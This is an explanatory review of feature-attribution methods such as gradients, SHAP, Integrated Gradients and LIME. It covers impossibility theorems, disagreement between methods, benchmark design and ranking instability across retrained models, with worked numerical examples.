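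The failures also occur in very simple families of models. For a·x² − x at x = 1, with baseline values that average 0 and have a mean square of 0.75, the score is 0.25·a − 1 and the slope is 2·a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is true of 31% of models if a follows a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues derive an error rate of at least a quarter for a wider family of such curves. Their calculation relies on baseline values that average zero, and baselines close to the input would cause far fewer errors.

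### How far gradients escape

A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour around the input, so changing the model elsewhere does not affect it. By the definition of a slope, it correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to the input, but how small the change must be depends on the model. For example, the function sin(100x)/100 has a slope of 1 at x = 0, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.1. Instead, the output falls by about 0.005, and it never exceeds 0.01.

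In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use a single definition of informativeness to study gradients, SHAP and Anchors. They start with all the models that the user considers possible, keep those that match the known prediction, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

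| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes | a function whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
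| Anchor with a precision of 100% | | a tree of any depth |

The result is least obvious for SHAP, because Shapley values use outputs from across the whole input space. But outputs at points that share no feature value with an input affect its scores only through the average output. A deep tree can put each point of a finite sample in a tiny leaf that contains only such points, and can then produce any outputs on the sample without changing the scores. This holds for explanations of any finite number of inputs.

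This standard is strict because it is based on what a user can rule out with certainty, without accounting for the possibility that training usually produces smooth models. But it is also lenient, since an explanation counts as informative even if it only restricts the outputs in a tiny region. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still suggest ideas for debugging or exploring data. For decisions with serious consequences, they recommend giving users information about the model's complexity or stability along with the scores.

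Whether a method is model-agnostic or additive does not determine whether its explanations pass this test. Gradients, SHAP and Anchors are in different cells of the two-by-two table, but all can be uninformative. An anchor with 100% precision is the exception because the model makes the same decision for every input in the region the anchor covers.

### Experiments with trained networks

A trained network may be much better behaved than the worst case in a theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test examples per network. To find out how each network really behaved, they made 20 copies of an example with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then used the scores for two tasks:

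- **Recourse:** decide whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The rule was to answer "raise" if the score exceeded a threshold.
- **Spurious features:** decide whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning that it varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. The rule was to answer "yes" if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, exceeded a threshold.

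The experiments covered 40 thresholds for each task. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of them. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. On the images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

However, the recourse rule puts complete scores at a disadvantage. The researchers centred the tabular features and used their average, zero, as one of the baselines for Integrated Gradients. In a linear model with a weight of 3, a feature at 1 then scores 3 and a feature at −1 scores −3, although raising the feature increases the output in both cases. A user could recover the weight by dividing the score by the feature's distance from the baseline, but the rule uses only the score. SHAP has the same problem because it compares the input with the training data. The problem disappears when the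 baseline is each feature's minimum, because no feature lies below it. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with that baseline.

Gradients and SmoothGrad return slopes directly, and so did the version of LIME in these experiments, which added small random noise to the features instead of masking them. Part of their advantage in recourse therefore comes from the rule. But a better rule would not make complete scores reliable in general. For 3x − x² at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, dividing the score of 2 by the distance of 2 gives a slope of 1, while the true slope is −1.

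The image experiments concerned changes to single pixels, while the software estimated SHAP values by hiding groups of pixels, so the experiments are weak evidence on whether a heat map highlights the right part of a photograph.

### The question that complete scores answer

The score of +2 for 3x − x² correctly measures how much the output would fall if x went from 2 back to 0. In any additive model, each feature's complete score equals the fall in output if that feature alone returned to its baseline. This equality can fail when features interact, as it does for x2 in the worked model, but the scores still sum to the whole difference from the baseline output.

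A bank that compares a rejected applicant with the average approved applicant can use complete attribution scores to divide the difference in the model's output among the input features. The scores do not show which small change would help the rejected applicant most.

A user who knows that a model is linear can infer how it responds to small changes, because one score determines the slope whenever the feature differs from its baseline. Knowing only that the model is additive is not enough, since the models in the proof are also additive. For additive models with smooth curves, a user can plot a feature's scores for many inputs against its values, as Bordt and von Luxburg did. For 3x − x², this plot would show the peak at x = 1.5, which cannot be seen from a single score.

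### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then testing the model on it. To find out whether raising x from 2 to 2.1 would increase the output of 3x − x², a user can run the model at 2.1, without needing gradients or a baseline.

A question about a whole range of values takes more queries. Suppose the user wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ, and knows that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature. If the output rises by ε somewhere in the middle of the range and then returns to its old value, that bump must be at least 2ε/L wide. The chance that n random queries all miss it is then at most:

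(1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a bump of 0.01, each query has at least a 40% chance of hitting the bump, so five queries find it at least 92% of the time. A model that ignores the feature never produces a false positive, because varying the feature doesn't change its output.

The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at about 20,000 for a detection rate above 90%. This is feasible for a small model, but not for a language model with a long prompt. The method also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. The theorem still holds for models that satisfy this limit, so assuming it would not solve the problem with complete attributions.

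### The disagreement problem

Users who run several methods on one prediction often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They worried when methods differed on the top features, their order or their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

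The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, one of news articles and one of photographs. Agreement varied greatly:

- For tabular data, gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between these two pairs was poor.
- For news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
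- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Some of these measures need to be compared with chance. One of the tabular datasets, on the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, has only seven features. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so a high overlap on this dataset means little.

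A separate online survey asked 25 researchers and practitioners how they choose between conflicting explanations. When they picked one of a pair, they often cited the method's theory or how recent it was, or said that the result matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model may well look wrong. Fourteen of the participants said they met such disagreements in their own work, and Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of those 14 had no principled way to resolve them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two measured fidelity.

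### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason for this pattern. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear formula g to the model f around the explained input x:

g* = argmin E[ loss(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and E is the average over such changes. The methods differ in the changes they consider and in whether the loss compares outputs or slopes:

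| Changes to the input | Methods |
|---|---|
| Add small random noise | Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous noise) |
| Scale the whole input towards zero | Integrated Gradients, gradient × input |
| Switch features off | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion |

DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit this scheme.

For 3x − x² at x = 2, the gradient gives the line 4 − x, and Integrated Gradients gives the line through the baseline and the input, which is x:

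| Value of x | Model | Line from the gradient | Line from Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.1 | 1.89 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The first line is accurate near the input, and the second is accurate at the baseline. Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the error of the best linear fit to the whole model. Only a linear model avoids this, because its best linear fit has no error.

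Methods can disagree even on a linear model, because some return weights and others return weights multiplied by feature values. For 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 at (1, 100), the gradients are 2 and 0.1, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 2 and 10. The two methods rank the features in opposite orders, but both are right, because gradients show the effect of raising each feature by one unit, while Integrated Gradients shows how much each feature adds to the output.

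On life expectancy data, explanations from LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input resembled one another, while gradients and SmoothGrad formed a separate group. Access to the model's internals therefore did not predict which methods would agree. The same two groups appeared when the researchers changed each method's lowest-ranked features and measured how little the output moved. The larger group did best when the researchers set these features to zero, and the smaller group did best when they added noise.

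### Benchmarks with known answers

Which method performs best depends on the kind of change, so a benchmark needs a definition of the right answer before it can be used to compare methods. Carmichael and Scheirer used formulas with known contributions, which suits complete scores. The recourse experiments used the direction of a small change as the right answer, which suits gradients.

How scores are processed also affects what users can conclude from them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME in a controlled benchmark on tabular data. It removes the signs of the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. For 3·x1 − 3·x2 at (1, 1), scores of 3 and −3 would both become 0.5. This puts all the methods on one scale but limits the comparison to each feature's share of importance, leaving out the direction and size of its effect.

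*Feature salience* (2026) uses images with and without a watermark, and images of different brightness. It tests five methods that need a network's internals, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of relevance propagation, along with two baselines that ignore the network. It concludes that explanations depend mainly on how prominent a feature is in the image, not on how much it helps with the task. These baselines are useful because an attribution map can highlight an obvious watermark whether or not the network uses it.

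### Rankings that change after retraining

So far the conclusions have been about one fixed model. Many users want to know which features matter in general, and retraining can change the answer. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved in May 2026 that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can have three properties at once:

- **Faithful:** it matches the importance scores of each model.
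- **Stable:** it is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** it puts one feature of every pair above the other.

"Complete" here does not mean that the scores sum to the output. The importance scores are global, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset.

The proof is short. If one model ranks income above debt and another ranks debt above income, a single fixed ranking cannot match both. The researchers checked this argument with the proof assistant Lean, but in the checked version they assume that such pairs of models exist rather than deriving this from correlation. To derive it, they assume that the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and that the training procedure treats them alike. They also need to rule out exact ties, and they acknowledge that they do so only informally.

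Two collinear features are equally likely to rank first across retrained models only if they are interchangeable. Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of collinear features as a coin flip, and suggest that income and debt-to-income ratio could each rank first in about half of all retrained credit models. But a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 does not make those two features interchangeable, so one could still rank first much more often. Their survey of 77 public datasets is better evidence that unstable rankings are common. They trained 20 models on each dataset and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets, counting a pair of features as unstable if its order flipped at a rate of at least 10%.

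Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution scores that satisfy both completeness and linearity. It has been misread as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

The usual remedy is to give up ranking every pair of features. Caraker and colleagues average the importance scores of about 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) more cautiously keep only the orderings shared by all models with good accuracy. In one example, they trained five neural networks on data in which x1 and x2 had symmetric roles. For a chosen input, four networks scored x2 higher and one scored x1 higher, so averaging the ranks put x2 first. Their method leaves x1 and x2 unranked but still places both above the other two features.

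Both remedies describe what similar models have in common. An applicant rejected by one model still needs an explanation of that model, whose ranking stays the same until someone retrains it.
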